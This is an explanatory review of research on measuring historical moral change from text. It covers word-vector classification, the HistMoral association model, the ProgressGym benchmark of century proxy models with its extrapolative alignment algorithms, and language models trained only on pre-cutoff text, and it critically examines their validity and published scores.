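Suppose "slavery" lies 1.08 from the centre of the virtue words and 1.10 from the centre of the vice words in one decade (the distances are invented). The log odds of virtue are 0.02, so the probability of virtue is 50.5%. If the distances in a later decade are 1.12 and 1.07, the log odds are −0.05 and the probability is 48.8%. The label changes from virtue to vice, although the probability moves by less than 2 points. The actual curve Xie and colleagues found for slavery trends downwards, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War.

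Real changes on this scale can be just as small. The moral relevance of "gay" rose significantly over the two centuries, but the fitted slope, taken as a change per year, adds up to only about 1 percentage point of probability. The word also meant something like "spirited" in the 1800s and referred to homosexuality by the 1930s, so the curve combines two subjects and can't show whether anyone's view of either one changed.

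Xie and colleagues checked the method by having it classify the seed words. The table shows its average accuracy over all decades and that of four alternative classification rules.

| Level | Guessing | Central-point model | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral relevance | 50% | 82% | 80–83% |
| Moral polarity | 50% | 89% | 89–91% |
| Moral category | 10% | 64% | 57–64% |

The vectors separate virtue words from vice words, even in decades long before the dictionary existed. But these seed words are the easiest cases, because psychologists chose them for their clear moral meaning. The score doesn't show that the position of "slavery" in the 1820s reflects what people thought of slavery at the time.

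The seed words also come from a modern list, and their meanings may have changed. If a seed word had no moral sense in 1820, it shifts the centre of its class away from the moral words of that decade, which changes every other word's score. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* (2024) applies the same classification to moral words themselves, decade by decade from 1800 to 1990, and supplements the modern dictionary with a historical thesaurus.

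### Rebuilding the associations of the past

A second approach uses word-association tests, in which participants see a cue such as "cigarette" and respond with the first words they think of. Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral Association Graph*, scored each cue by the share of responses that appear in the Moral Foundations Dictionary. This score predicted answers to the World Values Survey's ethical questions better than Xie and colleagues' method or GPT-3.5 did, but not better than GPT-4. It did less well on a finer-grained test, correlating at only 0.21 to 0.30 with how likely each word was to appear in news articles that express a given moral foundation.

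Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, extended the idea to the past with a system called HistMoral. It estimates two scores. If a cue has T responses, of which M are moral words, P of them positive and N negative, then

moral relevance = M / T

moral polarity = 1/2 + (P − N) / 2T

The researchers had no association tests from the 1850s, so they estimated these scores from text:

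1. For each decade, they built a network of words. Two words have a link if each is among the other's 100 strongest neighbours. The link's weight is max(0, log [p(i, j) / p(i)p(j)]), which is higher the more often the two words stand side by side than chance would predict.
2. They ran the decade's sentences through BERT, a language model from 2018, and averaged the vectors it produced for each word.
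3. They trained a graph neural network, a program that combines each word's vector with those of its neighbours, to predict moral scores. The training text came from the most recent period in each collection, and the correct scores came from association tests held between 2011 and 2018.
4. They applied the trained network to all the earlier periods.

One collection was the Corpus of Historical American English, which has over 400 million words and from which they used text from the 1850s to the 2000s. The other was 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. HistMoral produced scores for more than 20,000 concepts. Diseases, for example, had high moral relevance that rose over the 150 years, while the high relevance of gods, ghosts and other supernatural beings fell.

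### Checking scores when there was no survey

The researchers held back a fifth of the words from training and compared HistMoral's scores for them with the human association data. Using text from the 2000s, the correlation was 0.669 for moral relevance (937 words) and 0.675 for moral polarity (843 words). Text from the *New York Times* gave similar correlations of 0.645 and 0.665. The scores therefore account for a little under half of the variation in human associations.

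This test compares different words in the same decade. A model can correctly rank "sinner" above "exist" and still be wrong about whether divorce has gained or lost moral relevance since 1850. Correlations across survey questions have the same weakness. To trust the earlier scores, we also have to assume that the link between how people write and what comes to mind was the same in the 1850s as in the 2000s.

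This problem also affects the 0.744 rank correlation between HistMoral's scores for 117 categories of concepts and human data. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 0.565. Neither correlation measures change, and HistMoral had an advantage because it had trained on scores from the same human dataset.

BERT may also introduce temporal leakage. Its training text is modern, so its vector for a word in an 1850s sentence may carry associations that the word acquired later. Xie and colleagues' vectors avoid this problem because each set comes from a single decade's text.

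Ramezani and colleagues checked whether the scores for past decades match what we would expect from history. Diseases scored 2.24 standard deviations higher in moral relevance than random words from the same decades, and political leaders scored 0.75 higher than ordinary first names.

They also used a record of historical conflicts to compare countries and other groups in wartime and peacetime. In wartime, moral relevance was higher and polarity more negative, but by only 0.15 and 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen wartime relevance score would therefore exceed a randomly chosen peacetime one about 54% of the time. The losing side had somewhat higher relevance and more negative polarity than the winning side. Combined with a measure of general sentiment, the scores identified the loser 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

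The word list may account for part of these results. Ramezani and Xu's version of the dictionary counts "health" and "killer" as moral words, which makes a high score for cholera less surprising. The dictionary lists "war" as a word about loyalty, and for HistMoral the researchers reclassified it as negative because people rate it as unpleasant. The name of a country at war will often appear near "war", so the country's relevance score could rise and its polarity score fall without any new moral judgment of the country. The clearest wartime example, a large spike for "Axis" in the 1940s, has the same problem as "gay" because the word's meaning had changed from the line a wheel turns on to the name of a military alliance.

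The researchers tested whether the scores merely reflect proximity to moral words. For each concept, they calculated how much of its network weight linked it directly to words in the dictionary. Across 168,767 pairs of a concept and a period, this measure correlated with the moral relevance score at 0.53. The correlation was close to zero for diseases alone (0.083) and for political leaders alone (0.036).

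These figures show that the two measures differ. Ramezani and colleagues conclude that HistMoral captures deeper moral associations, but errors in either measure would also lower the correlation. A stronger test would take concepts on which the measures disagree and check which better matches independent evidence from the period.

Ramezani and colleagues report that increases in moral association went along with growing public concern in polls, though people can be concerned about an issue without judging it right or wrong. Ramezani and Xu used word associations that researchers in Argentina and Uruguay had collected from people before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among words that had gained moral associations, the 43 related to the pandemic gained more than 64 unrelated words did (p = 0.04). This is direct evidence that people's associations changed, but Ramezani and Xu calculated the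 change from the associations themselves, so it doesn't test whether dated text would have revealed the same change. Psychologists were collecting word associations long before 2011, and HistMoral's scores could be compared with some of those older results.

*Surveying the Dead Minds* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures attitudes such as traditionalism in classical Chinese writing by comparing passages with items from modern questionnaires. The researchers replaced the items with quotations of similar meaning from old texts rather than translating them. To train and test their models, they assumed that two passages are alike if their titles, which name virtues such as filial piety, are alike. The best model's similarity scores correlated with the similarity of the titles at only 0.43 on the validation data, but the method outperformed word vectors on every task and GPT-4 on most. The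 researchers also compared the method's results with historical data from outside the texts.

Mutaf and colleagues scored 54,614 Ottoman court records from 1513 to 1911 for individualism, collectivism and honour, and had three annotators with training in Ottoman history label 440 of them. The annotators found honour in only 31 of the 435 records with a usable label for it, so a method that never detected honour would have agreed with them 93% of the time. The models' success varied by concept and method, and high scores often reflected the legal and institutional language of the period. Expert readers can catch mistakes about what a text meant at the time, but they are modern readers applying modern definitions. Mutaf and colleagues warn that concepts developed largely in American psychology may not fit Ottoman society.

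### More moral attention is not a new verdict

Moralization is the process by which a subject gains moral significance. A subject can become more moralized without anyone changing their verdict on it. For instance, people who already disapproved of smoking may begin to see it as a moral failing rather than a bad habit, or both sides of a dispute may become more insistent.

HistMoral's polarity score doesn't fully separate the two kinds of change. Its formula divides the difference between the numbers of positive and negative responses by the total number of responses, including those that have nothing to do with morality. The invented cases below each have 100 responses.

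| Case | Positive moral words | Negative moral words | Relevance | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disapproval | 2 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Same balance, more moral attention | 6 | 30 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Bitter dispute | 18 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| No moral interest | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

In the first two cases, negative words outnumber positive ones by five to one, but polarity falls from 0.46 to 0.38 because more of the responses are moral words. A bitter dispute and complete indifference get the same polarity, and only the relevance score distinguishes them. Both scores are averages over a whole population of texts, so even together they can't show how opinions are distributed.

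A word can also score negatively for reasons other than a moral judgment of someone's conduct. HistMoral gives diseases a negative moral polarity, though few people think a disease can act wrongly. People may be blaming the sick, fearing contagion or just thinking of harm. The researchers controlled for general pleasantness by comparing diseases with other words of similar sentiment, and the difference remained. That makes simple dislike a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show who or what people were judging.

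Some researchers have tried to recover the reasons behind the associations. Ramezani and Xu extracted words that might explain why people moralize a subject. For "cigarette", these included "cancer", "unhealthy" and "stink". Only 15% of the extracted words matched those GPT-4 gave when asked for reasons, compared with 4% for a method based on word vectors, and GPT-4's list is a doubtful standard. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021) looks for the texts that account for a change in moral sentiment towards a person or other entity. Finding those articles narrows down the possible causes, but the newspapers may have followed a change in public opinion rather than caused it.

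### Whose opinions the text records

A collection of published writing leaves out most of the people who lived at the time. Enslaved Americans wrote very little of what was published about slavery in the 1850s, and most free Americans published nothing. Ramezani and colleagues acknowledge that genre and editorial policy also shape what survives, and that their *New York Times* results reflect the framing of a newspaper generally associated with liberal views.

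A change in who gets published can look like moral change. Suppose one group's writing gives an act an average polarity of 0.6, another group's gives it 0.3, and neither group changes its mind. If the first group's share of published text falls from 80% to 50%, the overall average falls from 0.54 to 0.45. Researchers would need to track the same kinds of writers over time to rule this out.

Court records cover more of society than books do. The Ottoman registers include family quarrels, guild disputes, murders and the freeing of slaves, and they name people who would never have written a book. However, those people appear only when something brought them to court, and in a scribe's summary written in legal language. Mutaf and colleagues therefore don't treat the records as representative of Ottoman society.

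### From describing change to predicting it

HistMoral has not yet been used to forecast moral change. Ramezani and colleagues call their approach primarily descriptive and suggest forecasting as later work, citing as a precedent a 2022 survey-based forecast of American moral opinion by Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson. Xie and colleagues also used their method to trace past shifts. Qiu and colleagues, however, make forecasting one of their tasks. Their text spans nine centuries and includes fiction, letters and legal records.

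The closest HistMoral has come to prediction is a correlation of only −0.144 between changes in a product's moral polarity and changes in its price, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Products that became more morally negative tended to become more expensive, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that rising prices may have caused the moral criticism, or that something else, such as a contamination scare, caused both.

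A proper test would hide the later decades, extrapolate each concept's curve from the earlier ones, and compare the result with the persistence baseline. Hiding the 2000s wouldn't be enough to test HistMoral, because its network learned from text of that decade and from human associations collected later. Researchers would have to test it on newer text or retrain it on older association data. They would also have to separate lasting change from brief swings, since moral relevance in the *New York Times* tended to be higher in presidential election years and to fall afterwards.

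A forecast of HistMoral's scores would predict estimates of what people think. If the scores for a concept are wrong in the same way every decade, a forecast could match the next score almost perfectly and still be wrong about people's views. A successful forecast would show only that moral language changes in a regular way. Testing whether a model also captures the reasons for the change would require cases in which those reasons disappear or reverse and the earlier trend gives no sign of it.

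## A benchmark built on nine centuries of text

ProgressGym, the 2024 benchmark that describes a model's moral leanings with 19 numbers, includes a task that requires forecasting moral change. Qiu and colleagues built it because they worried about value lock-in, in which present opinions become harder to correct. This could happen if millions of people rely on chatbots, which developers train to give the answers that people prefer today. The researchers point out that moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, has worked against lock-in in the past. They therefore propose "progress alignment", a family of training methods that learn how human values change and take the change into account.

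Researchers cannot rerun history with chatbots present, so ProgressGym uses human proxy models, which are language models that stand in for the people of a particular period. It has proxies for every century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first.

### The texts

The proxies were trained on 38 gigabytes of text, in about 1.8 million documents dated from 1221 to 2022. The shares below are calculated from the number of documents in each source and their average length.

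| Source | Documents | Share of the text | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | 3,130 | 3% | 1221–2011 |
| Early English Books Online | 60,221 | 18% | 1473–1865 |
| Internet Archive | 13,319 | 11% | 1770–2010 |
| Pile of Law | 1,752,484 | 69% | 1710–2022 |

Only Project Gutenberg has anything from before 1473, so the proxies for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries learned from some of its 3,130 books. Legal documents start in 1710 and make up more than two-thirds of the collection. If the proxies for 1600 and 1900 give different moral answers, this could be because one learned mainly from books and the other largely from legal documents. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the changing mix of sources may bias the results, and that the text is almost entirely in English and doesn't represent most cultures.

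The researchers first cleaned the text with simple rules, which removed about 15% of the characters in an average document, mostly stray symbols and notes about the file. They then passed the text in small pieces through Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. They instructed it to correct scanning errors, cut material by modern editors, and translate old English and foreign languages into modern English.

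This step may have changed the moral content. One published sample, dated 1491, advises on helping a dying person and now begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die", which is probably a mistranslation, since it makes little sense at a deathbed. Even a competent translator has to replace old moral terms with modern ones, so a proxy may learn the modern idea instead of the one people had at the time.

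The collection as a whole seems to record some large historical changes. GPT-4 rated sample passages on five themes, including religion and democracy, and a simpler program extended the ratings to the rest of the text. Ratings for religion peaked in the sixteenth century, during the Reformation, and fell sharply after the seventeenth. The earliest ratings are less reliable. For liberalism in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, the program's ratings were further from GPT-4's than a constant guess would have been.

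### A model for each century

Qiu and colleagues made the proxies from Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each century, they trained one copy of each model on that century's text, which gave 18 models. They then trained these to follow instructions, using about 3,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had picked as free of opinion and possible at any time in the past millennium. The release has 36 models because it includes each proxy before and after instruction training.

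Llama 3 had learned from a vast amount of modern text before it was trained on any from the thirteenth century. A proxy for the 1200s is therefore a modern model with further training on old text, and its earlier training included what later people wrote about serfdom, slavery and religious persecution.

The modern layer shows in a sample answer about the relation between God and the King. The answer from the 70-billion-parameter proxy for the thirteenth century was that in many monarchies people often consider the king to be God's appointee. The answer from the proxy for the twenty-first century was that the relation depends on cultural and religious context. The first answer puts more weight on God's authority, as it should, but it describes monarchy from the outside, like a modern encyclopedia. Models trained from scratch on old text avoid this particular problem.

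### Nineteen numbers

To compare the values of two models, the researchers give both the same questionnaire and reduce the answers to 19 numbers in four groups.

| Group | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|
| Basic morality | Willingness to follow rules against killing, causing pain, disabling, and taking away freedom or pleasure |
| Social morality | Willingness to follow rules against deceiving, cheating, breaking promises and breaking the law, and to do one's duty |
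| Values | Weight given to care, loyalty, fairness, authority and purity |
| Views | Leaning towards a traditional, modern, post-modern or "integrated" view of the world |

The researchers started with 1,868 questions from existing research and expanded them to 5,104 by varying their form and having a model write similar scenarios. Each question has fixed answers, and one of them counts towards the score. The profile of a model s is

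φ(s) = Σₓ m(x) Lₓ

where m(x) is the average probability that the model gives the counted answer to question x, over several wordings. Lₓ is a list of 19 zeros and ones that marks which dimensions the question belongs to. A question about lying, for example, has a one in the place for deception, so its probability adds to that number.

Qiu and colleagues removed questions that need knowledge of a particular time. Even so, one of their examples concerns a university student who missed a graded assignment and could make up a family tragedy as an excuse. It's unclear what a thirteenth-century answer would be, or how anyone could check whether the proxy gave it. The last four numbers also measure something broader than moral verdicts. One question in that group asks how to interpret a scientific discovery about the origin of the universe.

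### Three tasks

Each round of a task represents a century. The tested algorithm queries the proxy for that century, records which answers the proxy prefers, and trains its own model on those preferences. It has no direct access to the proxy's profile, much as a developer can observe people's answers but not the values behind them. The researchers then compare profiles using cosine similarity, written ⟨a, b⟩ below.

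The first task, PG-Follow, tests whether a model keeps up as values change:

U = Σₙ ⟨φ(ŝₙ), φ(θₙ)⟩

Here ŝₙ is the proxy for century n, and θₙ is the tested model after that century's round. A perfect match in all eight scored rounds gives 8 points.

PG-Predict rewards resemblance to later centuries:

U = Σₙ Σₘ maxₖ≥ₘ ⟨φ(ŝₖ), φ(θₙ)⟩

For each century m, the formula takes the model's highest similarity to century m or any later one, then adds up these values. Suppose there are three centuries, and a model's similarities to them are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, from earliest to latest. Its highest similarity is 0.9 from the first century onwards, 0.8 from the second and 0.7 from the third, for a total of 2.4. If the similarities are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 instead, the highest is 0.9 each time and the total is 2.7. The model that best matches the latest century scores higher, but the one that best matches the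 earliest still gets 89% of that score.

PG-Coevolve adds the influence of AI on people. It uses the same formula, but scores a simulated population instead of the AI. In each round, the AI trains on the population's answers. The researchers then train the simulated population on the AI's answers and on answers from the next century's proxy, which represents the influence of history. An AI that slows people's moral change should leave the population less like the later proxies.

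In the paper's pseudocode, the AI learns from the historical proxy, whose values it can't affect, so people's changed values never influence the AI in return. *Judge*, part of the documentation from PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group behind the benchmark, instead states that the AI queries the simulated population, as it must for the task to model influence in both directions.

### Following the present or extending the trend

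Qiu and colleagues tested two kinds of algorithm. One kind, lifelong alignment, trains the model on the latest century's preferences in every round. Its iterative version starts each round from the model that the previous round produced, while its independent version always starts from the original model.

Scored on later centuries, lifelong alignment works as a persistence baseline, because it trains the model only on present answers.

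Extrapolative alignment extends the trend in the answers to each question and trains the model on the result. It also has iterative and independent versions. Both kinds of algorithm can use either of two standard training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the chatbot to get high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a scoring model.

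Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a proxy's preference counts as −1 for one and +1 for the other. Theorem 1 in the paper extends the training objective with a standard formula for fitting a curve through known points. Applied to the preferences themselves, it reads

ω̃ₙ₊ₖ = Σⱼ ωⱼ Πᵢ≠ⱼ (n + K − i) / (j − i)

Here ωⱼ is the preference in century j, K (the k in ω̃ₙ₊ₖ) is the number of centuries to look ahead, and i and j run over the last M + 1 centuries. M is the degree of the curve, so M = 1 gives a straight line through two points and M = 2 gives a parabola through three.

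For a straight line one century ahead, the formula multiplies the latest preference by 2 and the one before it by −1. If the preference was −1 and then +1, the forecast is

2 × 1 − 1 × (−1) = 3

The sign of a forecast gives the predicted answer, and its size gives the strength of that prediction. A forecast of +3 adds three copies of the question to the training data, with the +1 answer preferred.

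Linear extrapolation can never forecast a change in preference when there are only two possible answers. If the last two preferences are the same, it forecasts that preference with strength 1. If they differ, it forecasts the latest one with strength 3. The forecast always matches the latest preference, so linear extrapolation trains the model on the same preferences as lifelong alignment and only puts more weight on those that have just changed.

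A parabola two centuries ahead can forecast a reversal. The formula multiplies the last three preferences by 3, −8 and 6, from oldest to latest. If they were −1, +1 and +1, the forecast is

3 × (−1) − 8 × 1 + 6 × 1 = −5

The parabola rises between the first two points, levels off, then falls to −1 one century ahead and −5 two centuries ahead. If +1 meant condemning slavery, the parabola would strongly predict renewed approval in a society that came to condemn it two centuries ago and has condemned it ever since. The curve turns down because condemnation didn't keep getting stronger, even though a preference coded as −1 or +1 cannot get any stronger.

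The table shows the possible patterns that end in +1. Reversing every sign in a pattern reverses the forecast. The researchers allow at most five copies of a question, so the last column shows what enters the training data.

| Last three preferences | Quadratic forecast | Answer and number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1, one copy |
| −1, −1, +1 | +11 | +1, five copies |
| −1, +1, +1 | −5 | −1, five copies |
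| +1, −1, +1 | +17 | +1, five copies |

The cap removes most of the difference between forecasts. Any question whose answer changed in the last three centuries gets five copies, and the rest get one. The forecast differs from the latest answer only when the answer changed once and then held. The proof of Theorem 1 leaves out the cap, so the theorem doesn't exactly describe the training for forecasts such as +11 and +17.

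The paper's main text describes the extrapolation in a second way, which disagrees with the theorem. It requires the M-th difference of the extended series to be zero. A first difference is the change from one century to the next, and a second difference is the change in that change. With M = 1, this condition allows no further change, so −1 followed by +1 gives a forecast of +1, not the +3 that a straight line would give. A straight line needs a second difference of zero, so the two descriptions differ by one order.

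The worked examples use the theorem's convention. That convention also fits a footnote in which Qiu and colleagues treat lifelong alignment as order-zero extrapolation, where every forecast repeats the latest value. Under the difference condition, order zero would instead set every forecast to 0, which means no preference. PKU-Alignment's *Examinee*, the documentation for the algorithms, gives no formula, so it doesn't confirm which convention the code follows.

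If the code follows the difference condition, the method described as quadratic extrapolates a straight line two centuries ahead. Its forecast is 3 times the latest preference minus 2 times the one before, which always has the same sign as the latest preference. In that case, none of the tested algorithms could forecast a reversed preference on any question.

### The results

All the published scores come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, which are far behind the models of late 2026. The researchers lacked the computing power to run the larger versions. Users can choose the 70-billion-parameter versions instead, according to PKU-Alignment's *Quickstart*, the guide to running the benchmark.

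According to the paper, full marks are 8 for following and 45 for predicting.

| Algorithm | Following, RLHF | Following, DPO | Predicting, RLHF | Predicting, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| Lifelong, independent | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 |
| Linear, iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 |
| Linear, independent | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 |
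| Quadratic, iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 |
| Quadratic, independent | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 |

With DPO, lifelong alignment, which makes no forecast, had the best prediction score at 31.68, or 70% of full marks. Linear extrapolation scored 31.33, and quadratic extrapolation did worst. The gaps are small and the paper gives no margin of error, so they don't show that extrapolation does harm, but they also provide no evidence that it helps.

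Extrapolation looks much better with RLHF. The best quadratic score for predicting was 29.49, compared with 23.25 for the best lifelong score, though every DPO score was higher than both. Repeated training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, and a round without usable answers scored zero. At the similarities typical of DPO, one such round would lower a score for following by nearly 0.9 points, while the best and worst DPO scores differ by only 0.41. The RLHF scores may therefore mainly reflect how often each algorithm broke the model, rather than how well it forecast. Qiu and colleagues attribute the quadratic method's success at following to its stability.

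They also take it as a hint that moral progress is complex that linear extrapolation always lost to either lifelong alignment or quadratic extrapolation. The DPO scores don't support that reading. In both tasks and both versions of the algorithm, the score falls as the curve becomes more complex. A simpler explanation is that the latest answers are a hard forecast to beat, as persistence baselines often are.

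The best evidence for extrapolation comes from the co-evolving task, which is also scored out of 45. With DPO, quadratic extrapolation scored 38.96, lifelong alignment 36.65 and linear extrapolation 36.54. But lifelong alignment with RLHF scored 38.65, so quadratic extrapolation's overall lead was only 0.31 points. Both kinds of extrapolation failed with RLHF because the training broke the model.

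Qiu and colleagues call all these results exploratory and "far from conclusive", and offer hypotheses for later research. One is that DPO suits this kind of training better than RLHF, since it did better in 13 of 15 comparisons.

### Which centuries count

The printed formula for the prediction score compares the model after each round with all nine centuries, including past ones, which a prediction score should leave out. The paper's pseudocode does the same. A perfect score over nine rounds would then be 81, but the stated maximum is 45. That equals 9 + 8 + … + 1, which fits a comparison with only the current century and later ones.

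The scores also suggest that past centuries didn't count. An algorithm gets the same historical answers in the following and predicting tasks, so it should produce nearly the same models in both. Iterative lifelong alignment with DPO had an average similarity of 0.88 to the current century over eight rounds. Under the printed formula, the current century and every earlier one would each add at least that much to the score. Round n would add at least about 0.88 × n, so eight rounds would total at least about 0.88 × 36 = 31.7. The published score is 31.68, which would leave no credit for similarity to later centuries.

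More plausibly, each of the eight rounds counted only later centuries. The maximum would then be 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36, and a score of 31.68 would be 88% of it, the same share as in the following task. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and it contradicts the stated maximum. PKU-Alignment's documentation doesn't settle the matter, because it describes the prediction judge only as evaluating the algorithm's performance.

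The prediction task measures little beyond what the following task measures. Across the six algorithms that used DPO, scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.97. If foresight were a separate skill, some algorithm should have done noticeably better on one task than on the other. The scores would also correlate this closely if the proxies for different centuries were so similar that matching one meant matching the next.

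### How much the proxies differ

Qiu and colleagues compared the nine original proxies with one another. On worldviews, proxies for distant centuries were generally less alike than proxies for neighbouring ones, as gradual historical change should produce. On the five moral foundations, the proxies for all the centuries were highly similar.

The researchers suggest that some basic parts of morality have been fairly stable throughout history. But the proxies would also resemble one another if training on old text had hardly changed the moral answers of Llama, the model they all came from. The researchers concede that the proxies reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and they later trained a second set to reflect those trends better.

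They plotted the profiles of this second set beside that of the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they used as a control. This comparison can help show how far the old text moved each proxy. However, they didn't run the unmodified model through the three tasks, so we don't know how a model with no historical training would score.

The results also don't include a model that never updates. The four baseline algorithms that PKU-Alignment documents are the lifelong and extrapolative methods, each with RLHF or DPO, and all of them update their models. Even lifelong alignment learns each new century's answers. In the paper's pseudocode, the tested model starts as a copy of the first proxy. Testing that copy unchanged would show how much of the score requires no learning.

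To beat the best published score for following, an unchanged model would need an average similarity to the proxies of only a little over 0.88. It might well reach that, because all the models come from Llama 3 and cosine similarity tends to be high between profiles of positive numbers. If each of the 19 numbers were a random value between 0 and 1, two unrelated profiles would have an average similarity of about 0.75, and a random profile would score about 6 out of 8. The real profiles may not be distributed this way, but without a baseline for comparison, a score of 7.03 is hard to interpret.

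These problems would be fairly easy to fix. Researchers could score the unmodified Llama and an unchanged first proxy, subtract the average profile before measuring similarity, and count only later centuries. They could also check the proxies against evidence left out of their training, such as old letters or court records in which people judged particular acts.

### Use since 2024

Qiu and colleagues set up a public leaderboard and invited researchers to submit algorithms and tasks. Two copies of the file listing for PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym-LeaderBoard*, made about four months apart, both show a runtime error, and no file changed between them. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the benchmark's code as 30 March 2025.

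A funding proposal for further work, posted on Manifund, describes ProgressGym and its offshoots as still at an early stage. It sets a much larger goal, a form of alignment that would converge on "perfect moral progress" given enough computing power. None of these records includes a score from another research group, though later work elsewhere may exist. The 2024 scores are not enough to judge how well current models would do.

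### New moral concepts

Even with better proxies, extrapolation would work only on questions that people in earlier centuries could have answered. For example, informed consent, the idea that a doctor may treat a patient only after explaining the risks and getting the patient's agreement, became a standard part of medical ethics in the twentieth century. A researcher in 1700 would have had no earlier answers about it to extrapolate from, and probably wouldn't have thought to include the question.

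Qiu and colleagues call this a foundational challenge for any method that learns from historical data. Such methods can project that people will care more or less about something they already have a concept for, but can't easily produce new concepts, which the researchers think have been a primary force in moral progress.

ProgressGym can't measure this ability either. Its algorithms need the same questions and answers in every century, so the researchers removed questions that refer to relatively new terms or things. The questionnaire therefore leaves out much of the moral change that depended on a new idea. An algorithm could match all the later proxies on the questionnaire and still be unable to derive the idea of informed consent from the opinions of 1700.

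In a talk about the benchmark, Qiu and colleagues described two routes to progress alignment. One follows or predicts the changes recorded in data. The other relies on reflection, and they gave Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as its philosophical model. They considered the first more objective and the second more powerful and expressive, and hoped to combine them.

The three ProgressGym tasks belong to the first route. A model scores well on them if it resembles later centuries, whether or not later values are better or people in an earlier century would have accepted them after hearing the arguments. For the second route, Qiu and colleagues suggest using language models to help with moral philosophy, which might produce new concepts by reasoning about cases. A test of that approach would have to judge the model's arguments, which a profile of 19 numbers doesn't record.

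## Models trained only on old text

ProgressGym's century models all started out as Llama 3, a modern model, so when one of them correctly predicts moral change, the prediction may come from later text that Llama 3 was trained on. Developers of history language models try to avoid this temporal leakage by training them from scratch, using only text dated before a chosen year.

### Why instructions do not remove hindsight

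A modern model told to answer as if the year were 1914 can't reliably set aside what it has learned about later events, though prompting it this way would be much cheaper than training a model only on old text. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare the modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the war that followed.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested prompting and fine-tuning. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. They then ran the continuations through a separate program trained to estimate publication dates, and its estimates peaked in the twenty-first century. The distance between the date distributions for GPT-4o's prose and the real passages was 0.310, where 0 means the distributions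 are the same. Giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one didn't reduce the distance (0.350). For GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, the distance was 0.006.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages brought it to 0.002, but this program probably responds to style and can miss a modern idea in convincing period prose. The researchers therefore chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as the disease beriberi, which writers often attributed to a fungus. Expert readers saw a real passage beside answers from three models and had to pick the real one. They picked it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. If readers had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have picked them about equally often.

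Experts also found it hard to say whether a single passage was plausible for 1914. Three of them agreed on 79% of the answers, only moderately better than chance. One difficulty was deciding how ethnocentric a writer of that year should sound. Nobody alive can reliably judge whether a model's moral attitudes fit the period, so a test has to rely on documents.

### Three models with a cutoff

The table shows three of the larger history language models. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

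| Model | Parameters | Training text | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presented Talkie, a language model trained on English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a twin trained on the modern web, with the same design and amount of training computation, for comparisons between old and modern text.

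Göttlich and two co-authors belong to the University of Zurich team behind Ranke-4B, a family of models with five different cutoff years, which are listed in a summary of the project on daily.dev. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM. Almost 98% of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and training went over all of the training text about two and a half times.

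Old text is scarce, which limits what these models can do. In the HellaSwag test, a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, and guessing scores 25%. Luo and colleagues report 49.8% for Talkie and 36.1% for TypewriterLM. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with an eighth of Talkie's parameters, scored 48.8%, and Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, scored 65.9%.

The modern wording of the test explains part of the gap. When the researchers rewrote about 2,000 of the questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell to 54.0%. The modern model still did better, so a history language model may fail to predict a moral change simply because it is weak.

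### How later text gets in

Modern text is hard to filter out by date because libraries add ownership stamps and catalogue entries to the books they scan, and websites add addresses and notices. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Library catalogues can also date every volume of a journal by its first issue, so later volumes can end up in the training text. TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a likely source, a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training text included recent volumes of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

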